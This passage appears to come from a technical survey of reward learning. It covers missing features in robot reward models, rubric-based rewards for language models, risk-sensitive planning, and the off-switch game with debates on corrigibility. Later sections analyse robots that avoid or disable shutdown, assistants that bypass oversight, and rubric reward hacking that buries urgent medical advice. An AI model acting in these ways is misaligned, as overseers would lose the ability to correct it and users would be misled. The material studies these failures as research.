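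The robot follows an order only if some weight vector makes it the best choice. Suppose the deployment map has a third route, F, with fourteen steps on dirt, and Alice orders the robot to take D. If the robot counts only steps, a negative weight selects C and a positive weight selects F, so it will overrule her however often she repeats the order. Adding lava cells to its feature list solves this, because the true weights select D. With one feature and no ties, only two of ten actions can be best, those with the highest and lowest values. Longer feature lists generally allow more actions to be best, so a robot with too short a list mistakes many sensible orders for errors.

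Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features. Weights fitted to a single order will select the ordered action if any weights can, as long as the fit allows large enough weights. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether weights fitted to each order alone would have selected the ordered action. If they often would not, which suggests that features are missing, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test increased the reward of robots with missing features, and robots with complete feature lists did as well as before.

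Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few. Their surplus features were random numbers unrelated to the relevant ones, so a model can easily learn to ignore them. Surplus features in real lists can cause more trouble, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when they replaced designed features with raw observations.

### Detecting a missing feature

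The reliability parameter β can also reveal a missing feature. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour. If the estimate is low under every weight vector, they conclude that the feature list is probably incomplete. This requires weight vectors of a fixed length, because behaviour depends only on the product βw.

Suppose Alice always chooses D from C, D and F. If a robot counts only steps, no combination of weight and β gives this choice a probability above 36%, barely more than the 33% of a random choice, so her perfectly consistent choices look almost random. If the robot also counts lava, the true weights and β = 1 give her choice a probability of 88%, which approaches 100% as β grows. But if the map had only C and D, a preference for long routes would explain her choices perfectly, and β would not reveal that a feature was missing.

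The 2018 paper applies this to people who push a robot arm to correct it. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from her body, and it also sinks towards the table. A robot that knows about the table but not about her body would normally conclude that she wants the arm lower. But a weaker push straight down would have lowered it just as much, so that explanation fits poorly. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

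where u is the push, u* is the weakest push that would have produced the same features, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. For an arm with seven joints and a push with ‖u‖² = 10, β̂ is 3.5 if ‖u*‖² is 9, and 0.5 if it is 3. The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows, and makes a smaller update to the weights when this probability is low.

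In one study, twelve people each made single corrections to a robot arm carrying a cup. β̂ was significantly higher when the feature they were correcting was on the robot's list (p = 0.0017). In a second study with twelve people, participants corrected the height or the angle of the cup. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than fixing it when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but the two methods performed alike when the robot had it (p = 0.9991).

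Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising because the robot only learns to disregard corrections it cannot explain. If it has no feature for the cup's angle, for example, the cup stays tilted even when someone wants it upright.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced a high β for the right weights. The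 robot had no feature for the cup's distance from the participant, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was low for all weights.

The method failed when participants started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

False alarms are also possible, because demonstrations can look noisy even when the relevant feature is on the robot's list. The table feature added up the cup's distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path under that feature lowers the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy individually. The robot identified the right weights only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

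### Learning new features from people

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a person teach the robot a missing feature directly. When β falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

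Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a single trace provides many comparisons. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these, using a version of the noisily rational model to allow for mistakes. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

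The comparison method used demonstrations of the whole task to train a neural network reward. In three tasks on a real robot arm, each with one unknown feature, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward for every amount of data tested. In a simulated version, twelve people taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to expert-taught features than to untrained networks. The resulting rewards still outperformed those learned from demonstrations, although experts had given the demonstrations on the physical robot.

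All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort, and that features with sudden jumps would be cumbersome to teach. Lava is such a feature, since a cell either contains it or does not. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because irrelevant measurements happened to vary with the relevant ones. The extended version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn offline, where the person teaches each feature separately before teaching how they combine.

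Some features are easier to describe in language than to show through movement. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the feature list after a spoken or written correction. FLEX can add a missing feature, remove an irrelevant one or change how general a feature is. If someone objects to coffee near her laptop, FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronic devices and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then determine the weights.

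Some of the tests used small grid worlds with dangerous terrain, where behaviour was scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX consistently earned higher reward than the alternatives across the study's simulations and real-robot tests.

Broadening a feature could protect a robot from a hazard nobody has mentioned. If Alice objected to a swamp and the language model turned her objection into a feature for dangerous terrain, the robot could avoid lava the first time it encountered any. But FLEX still needs a first correction, and it assumes that the person has watched the robot and seen what is wrong with its behaviour.

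### When a sum lets features compensate for one another

Even a complete list can fail if the features should not be added up. In a weighted sum, enough of one feature makes up for a lack of any other that has a nonzero weight. Developers of language models face this problem when they train with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. If each score sₖ is 0 or 1, dividing by the total weight gives the weighted share of criteria met:

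R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives a weight of 5 to one critical criterion, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and a weight of 2 to each of three easy criteria. A response that meets only the easy criteria scores 6/11, and one that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/11.

Raising the critical weight to 7 would fix this rubric, since the scores would then be 7/13 and 6/13. But no weights work if two critical criteria have value only together, such as naming the right drug and giving a safe dose. For either one alone to add nothing, both weights must be zero, and then meeting both adds nothing either.

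*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In medicine, a language model scored responses on coverage, the kind of rubric score that training optimises, and on appropriateness, which uses separate criteria written by physicians. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

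The table gives results for the smaller model in medicine. ProRubric is the study's own method.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
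| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

ProRubric divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the example, grouping the critical criterion with one easy criterion would lower the score for meeting only the easy ones from 6/11 to 4/11. Meeting both of the grouped criteria would score 7/11, but meeting only the critical one would score nothing, so the score depends on how the criteria are grouped.

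Changing the weights did not help, which supports the view that the form of the reward matters more than the weights, although the study tested only one reweighting in medicine. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results don't show that the right replacement is to require every criterion to be met. In all the versions that did better, the judge no longer scores each criterion separately.

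ProRubric's model still scored 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness. The reward adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still raise it, and responses grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The harm from compensation varies by domain. In other domains, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

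In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but change which criteria count. At each training step they remove a random part of the rubric, typically 30% to 50%, and score all responses to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. They use a weaker judge for training and a stronger one to check the results on new tasks.

Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Dropout of about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peaks changed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout,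 compared with 21.5 points without it.

In the four-criterion example, removing one criterion at random could help. When an easy criterion is removed, a response that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/9, and one that meets only the easy criteria scores 4/9. The critical response therefore wins in three draws out of four. Yang and colleagues train with a method that rescales rewards within each group of responses. If a group contained only these two responses, every draw would count equally and training would favour the critical one. With five easy criteria instead of three, the easy response would win every draw, so removing a criterion at random would not help.

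Yang and colleagues show that, before this rescaling, dropout changes only the overall size of the average incentive. They consider the added noise, which is largest for responses that depend on a single criterion, a plausible but unestablished explanation for the benefit. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than ordinary training.

Dropout is less effective when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which further improved the stronger judge's score.

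### Moving the non-linearity into the features

The standard reply to both forms of the objection is that a linear reward can use non-linear features. In the drug and dose example, Alice could add a feature that equals 1 if the response meets all the critical criteria and 0 otherwise, and give it all the weight for the critical criteria. ProRubric applies the same idea, since each group's verdict is a new feature and the reward is still a weighted sum.

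With enough features, a linear reward can express any reward that adds up over states. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions and used one feature for each region, so any reward that is constant within each region is linear in those features. With one feature per cell, a linear reward could express any reward on the grid.

Longer feature lists need more data. Under the bound on demonstrations given earlier, for the same accuracy and chance of failure, three features require about 2,900 demonstrations, 64 require about 100,000, and one per cell requires about 44 million. These are worst-case figures, but with one feature per cell the robot also cannot generalise to cells it has not seen rewards for, so if Alice penalises lava in one cell, it learns nothing about lava in the next.

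### How much a residual can cost

Another reply is that a nearly linear reward may be good enough. Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the extra loss is at most of order ‖ε‖∞, where ε is the part of the reward that the features cannot express and ‖ε‖∞ is its largest absolute value in any state.

If the robot matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, the linear parts of their rewards are equal. Only the residuals can differ, by at most 2‖ε‖∞ in each step. With a discount factor γ, the total loss is at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), which is 200‖ε‖∞ for γ = 0.99.

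The bound is useful when the true reward is nearly linear. If the true penalty for a grass cell varies by up to 0.1 around Alice's value of 2, a robot that matches the expert over twelve steps loses at most 2.4. For lava, the residual is −10 on lava cells and 0 elsewhere, so the loss can reach 10 per step, or 120 over twelve steps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior assigns some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, if the robot saw the terrain in Lavaland only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would come close to the true reward.

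For example, suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Leaving aside the penalty for each step, weights of −10 on red and −2 on green give the target a reward of −12. No weights can penalise both lava and grass and also reward the target. If the intended rewards are −10 for lava, −2 for grass and +1 for the target, the fit with the smallest maximum error gives −5.67, +2.33 and −3.33. The error is 4.33 for each terrain. The residual bound still holds, but the robot prefers standing on grass to reaching the target.

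Adding a non-linear feature, the product of red and green, solves the problem. The product is 1 for the target and 0 for lava and grass, so giving it a weight of 13 raises the target's reward from −12 to +1. Alice could discover that she needs this feature from her design map, which contains both grass and a target. But no feature computed from colour can separate hot rock from cold rock of the same colour. The robot would need another sensor to tell them apart, and Alice might not have a reason to install one.

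In the Lavaland experiments with 50 raw measurements per cell, the robot avoided lava without a lava feature. With so many measurements, the average readings of four terrains will almost never be linearly dependent, unlike the colors yellow, red and green, so some linear reward can give each terrain any average value the designer wants. This supports Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few.

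But a longer list makes missing features harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more expressive features can more easily explain behaviour that has another cause. Suppose Alice's list also included shade, and route D happened to be the shadiest of C, D and F. A liking for shade would then explain all her choices, β would be high, and the robot would look for shade on the next map instead of avoiding lava.

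## When uncertainty over the weights changes the best choice

Suppose Alice's feature list does include lava, and only its weight is uncertain. Views on proxy rewards differ most on how the robot should handle this uncertainty. Correcting the weights removes it before the robot sets off, while worst-case planning treats it as a danger. A robot that maximises expected reward ignores the amount of uncertainty, unless it can learn more about the weight before it acts.

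### Why averaging removes the uncertainty

Suppose an agent gives the weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. The expected reward of a trajectory is

E[wᵀφ(ξ)] = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼᵀφ(ξ) = (Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ)ᵀφ(ξ) = E[w]ᵀφ(ξ).

The second step works because a trajectory has the same features whichever weights are correct. The agent therefore ranks trajectories as it would if it were certain that the average weights were correct. The same holds for policies, with μ(π) in place of φ(ξ), as long as the agent learns nothing about the weights during the run. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe the result as well known and stress this condition.

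Uncertainty can still change the choice when the average weight differs from the proxy weight. Alice gave lava a weight of 0. If the robot considers −10 and 0 equally likely, the average is −5, so route C scores −16 and route D scores −12. The robot therefore takes route D, around the lava, even though it has no aversion to risk.

Now suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The average is 0, the same as Alice's proxy.

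| Lava weight | Route C | Route D | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −12 | D |
| 0 | −6 | −12 | C |
| +10 | +14 | −12 | C |
| Average of the three | −6 | −12 | C |
| Lowest of the three | −26 | −12 | D |

A robot that maximises expected reward chooses route C, just as a robot that takes the proxy reward literally would, even though it is very uncertain about the weight on lava. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not maximise expected reward in Lavaland, where doing so would have discarded the uncertainty that inverse reward design had computed.

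### What an answer is worth

The averaging result fails if the robot can ask about the lava weight first. If the answer is truthful, the robot takes D when the weight is −10 and C otherwise, so its expected reward is (−12 − 6 + 14)/3, or about −1.33. Its expected reward without an answer is −6, so the answer gives a gain of 4.67. Since each step reduces reward by 1, the robot should take up to 4.67 extra steps to ask.

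In general, the value of learning the weights before acting is

E[max over ξ of wᵀφ(ξ)] − max over ξ of E[w]ᵀφ(ξ).

The expected value of a free answer about the weights is never negative, because the agent could always ignore it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces the general result to Good's 1967 theorem that someone who maximises expected utility, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, never expects to lose from free information.

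The gain comes from a correlation between the weights and the behaviour. After asking, the robot takes eight steps and crosses 4/3 lava cells on average. At the average weights, this would score −8, which is worse than route C's −6. But the robot crosses lava only when lava is harmless or good. The resulting covariance between the lava weight and the number of lava cells crossed adds 6.67 to the expected reward.

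An informative question about the weights has no value if no answer would change the robot's choice. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −4 or −10, learning which is correct removes one bit of uncertainty, but the robot takes route D in both cases.

An agent often has to start work before its questions about the weights are answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before baking a cake. They argue that such an agent has to balance earning reward now, learning about the reward and keeping its options open. For example, if routes C and D share their first few steps, the robot can set off at once and ask about the weights before the routes split.

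### The cost of caution

A worst-case planner takes route D. Its reward is 26 lower than route C's if lava is worth +10 per cell, 6 lower if lava is worth nothing, and 14 higher if the weight is −10. The three weights are equally likely, so D's reward is 6 lower than C's on average.

Giving up expected reward for caution is hard to justify if the weights and the probabilities are both sound. The weight of −10 is already meant to express how bad lava is, so counting that case more heavily than its probability warrants seems to count the harm twice. A better defence of caution is that the probabilities are guesses. Alice's design map gives the robot no evidence about lava, so the equal probabilities come entirely from its prior. If the robot raised the probability of −10 from a third to more than 53% and split the rest equally between the other two weights, maximising expected reward would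 also favour D.

Worst-case planning also gives the robot no reason to ask whether lava is harmful. Its lowest possible reward is −12 whether or not it gets an answer, because the answer might be that lava is harmful. If asking took even a single step, the robot would refuse. It would need some other measure to recognize that a question was worth asking.

Regret is such a measure. Route C has a largest possible regret of 14 and route D has one of 26, so a robot that minimises its largest regret takes C. Under the same uncertainty, a robot that guards against a low reward makes the opposite choice. A truthful answer would reduce the largest regret to 0.

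### Conditional value at risk

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object both to ignoring risk and to planning only for the worst case. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner faces much less risk from an unfamiliar floor pattern. A car that planned only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

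They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level α, CVaR is the average reward over the worst 1 − α of the probability mass. With α = 0.95, it is the average over the worst 5%. With α = 0, it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst case.

Suppose the lava weight is −10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A robot that maximises expected reward switches from C to D when p exceeds 30%, and one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.95 switches at 1.5%. A worst-case planner takes D for any p above zero.

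Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises a blend of the two measures:

λ · E[reward] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[reward].

For the three equally likely lava weights and α = 0.95, route C scores −26 + 20λ and route D scores −12, so the robot takes C if λ is above 0.7. Given a sample of weight vectors, a linear program finds the best policy in polynomial time. A related measure, the reward at the edge of the worst 5%, is much harder to optimise and does not depend on how bad the cases beyond that edge are. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

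The first test used only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory can replace a machine's parts or leave them alone, and the machine passes through four stages of ageing. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. The policy never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Policies with λ between these values had slightly lower expected reward but did much better in the worst 1%.

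The second test resembles Alice's problem. A demonstrator crosses a grid on white cells, which suggests that red cells are worse but doesn't show by how much. From some starting cells, the shortest way out runs through red. The policy for the average reward took this shortcut. With all the weight on CVaR, BROIL's choice depended on the reference point, as in worst-case planning. It avoided red completely when it compared each reward with the demonstrator's. When it used absolute rewards, it crossed one red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and a longer route has more of them.

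BROIL beat a worst-case method and the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues on both expected reward and CVaR. Those two methods were designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts, and behaved partly at random as a result. But the comparison scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, which favours BROIL. It also doesn't show how BROIL performs when the posterior is wrong. If the robot assigns a 0.1% probability to lava being harmful when the right figure is 10%, CVaR at α = 0.95 still sends it along route C.

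### From asking to deferring

A robot can have a reason to let a person overrule it, because the person's answer can help it choose better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as players in a game who both receive the person's reward, though only the person knows its parameters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies needs no information about the past beyond the robot's current posterior over those parameters. If the person stops acting and the robot receives no more evidence, the robot maximises the reward averaged over its posterior, as in the result above.

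While the person is still acting, she has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot what she values. In the paper's example, she first makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.52 and she considers only the value of her own work, she makes two paperclips. The robot then concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, for a total of 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

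The off-switch game applies the same model to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot wants to maximise the person's reward but is uncertain about U. If she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, the robot's incentive to wait is

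Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero.

Suppose route C is the proposed action and route D replaces being switched off. U is then −14, 6 or 26. On average, acting at once is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10.67, so Δ is 4.67, the same as the value of a truthful answer about lava. Alice doesn't have to state the weight, because her yes or no settles the only choice that depends on it.

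People also make mistakes. If the person allows the action with probability π(U), then

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |E[U]| · Pr(correction),

where a correction means that she overrides the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a normal prior, for which the covariance equals σ²E[π′(U)], but the version with the covariance holds for any prior with a finite variance. For Alice, it gives 6.67 − 6 × 1/3 = 4.67. If the off switch were triggered by something unrelated to U, such as lightning, the covariance would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

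The covariance is also zero if the robot is certain of U. Any chance of a wrong correction then makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in another version of the game, where a robot dealing with a boundedly rational person leaves the switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

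Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the incentive fails

How much human error a robot should tolerate depends on its prior. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking her is worth (32 − 46ε)/3, so the robot should ask as long as ε is below about 30%. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering a hotel booking whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring to a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5, so the assistant should defer only if the user's error rate is below about 1.2%.

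Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. A robot that defers must do what the person says, while a robot that only learns can listen and then do something else. At an error rate of 2%, the hotel assistant would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the room whatever the user said. The theorem on free information therefore supports asking more strongly than obeying.

Risk aversion about the weights can also make a planner less open to correction. A worst-case planner that proposes route C to a fallible Alice might receive a mistaken yes and score −26, so it takes D without consulting her. This is harmless here because D is safe. Neth notes that some risk-averse decision rules lead agents to refuse free information because it might mislead them.

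*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines two other assumptions in the off-switch game, that asking has no downside and that the game has only one round. If a question is as bad for Alice as five steps, the robot takes route C without asking, despite a one-in-three chance that lava is harmful. With many rounds, a robot that is switched off also loses its future opportunities. Suppose that in a game of 100 rounds, one action is worth −1 and another +1. A robot that proposes the bad action and is told to switch off does better by staying on and proposing the other. If the person can answer "wait" as well as "off", the robot again has an incentive to switch off when told, because she would then choose "off" only if nothing better remained.

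The robot may also know things that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a program that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
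|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for version 2.0, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore avoids oversight even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. If the assistant told her everything it knows, it could safely let her decide. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, but not all of it, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

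### The objection that deference ends

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A robot that expects people to know something about its goal could do better by its own measure if, instead of letting them switch it off, it stayed on, learned what they know and then pursued the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2016, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

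Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help. Once the robot expects no more useful evidence, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and from then on behaves as if it were certain of the average weights, as in the result that opened this section.

This is harmless if the robot has learned the right weights. Suppose instead that its prior allows lava to be worth only 0 or +10. Route C is better in both cases, so Alice's answer has no value to the robot. If she says no anyway, a robot that models her as noisily rational with β = 1 concludes that lava is worth 0 and that she made a mistake, and it still prefers C by 6.

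Carey (2017) gives an example of a similar failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so learning θ does not correct it. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the highest possible reward of 2.

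Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the instruction, the person has a strategy worth 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the states where the instruction works if it can.

### Replies to the objection

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a robot would maximise the average only if it could learn nothing more, and that until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that the robot can become certain of something badly wrong only if its prior assigns the truth zero probability, which a designer should never allow. He added that if the robot ended up with a slightly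 wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any rule people now know how to write, the average at that point would be far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that people cannot correct.

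For a linear reward, whether a prior over the weights can include the true reward depends largely on the features. If the list of features is complete, a prior can give some probability to every direction of the weights, and Alice's choices on suitable maps will eventually rule out the wrong ones. If the list omits lava, no prior over the listed features' weights includes the true reward. Russell's figure of 99.9% also refers to the benefit people receive, not to the accuracy of the weights, and even a small error in a weight can greatly reduce that benefit.

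*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers a more limited defence. In its examples, a robot that fails to switch off usually pauses, gathers information or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to carry out a plan the person has just rejected. A robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, so asking only when it is truly uncertain may be better than strict obedience. This defence requires the robot's uncertainty to be well calibrated, which is the point in dispute.

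*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will usually treat their goals as settled, in which case uncertainty gives them no reason to defer. The paper offers no proof and acknowledges that training which rewards deference could instead make deference a stable trait, whatever the agent believes about its goals.

Designers can also make deference a separate objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines five objectives, with gaps between their weights so large that no gain on a lower-weighted objective can make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one. For example, Alice could add a feature for overriding her instructions and give it a weight of −100. Her robot expects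 to gain at most 26 by ignoring her, so overriding her instructions would never be worthwhile.

One of the five objectives is to keep the off switch accessible, which addresses Carey's case of a robot that avoids the instruction. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation even when the system learns each objective imperfectly, but this limit depends on the size of the learning errors. The robot no longer has to be uncertain about lava to obey, but it must still recognise an instruction, using a feature that works on maps Alice has not seen.
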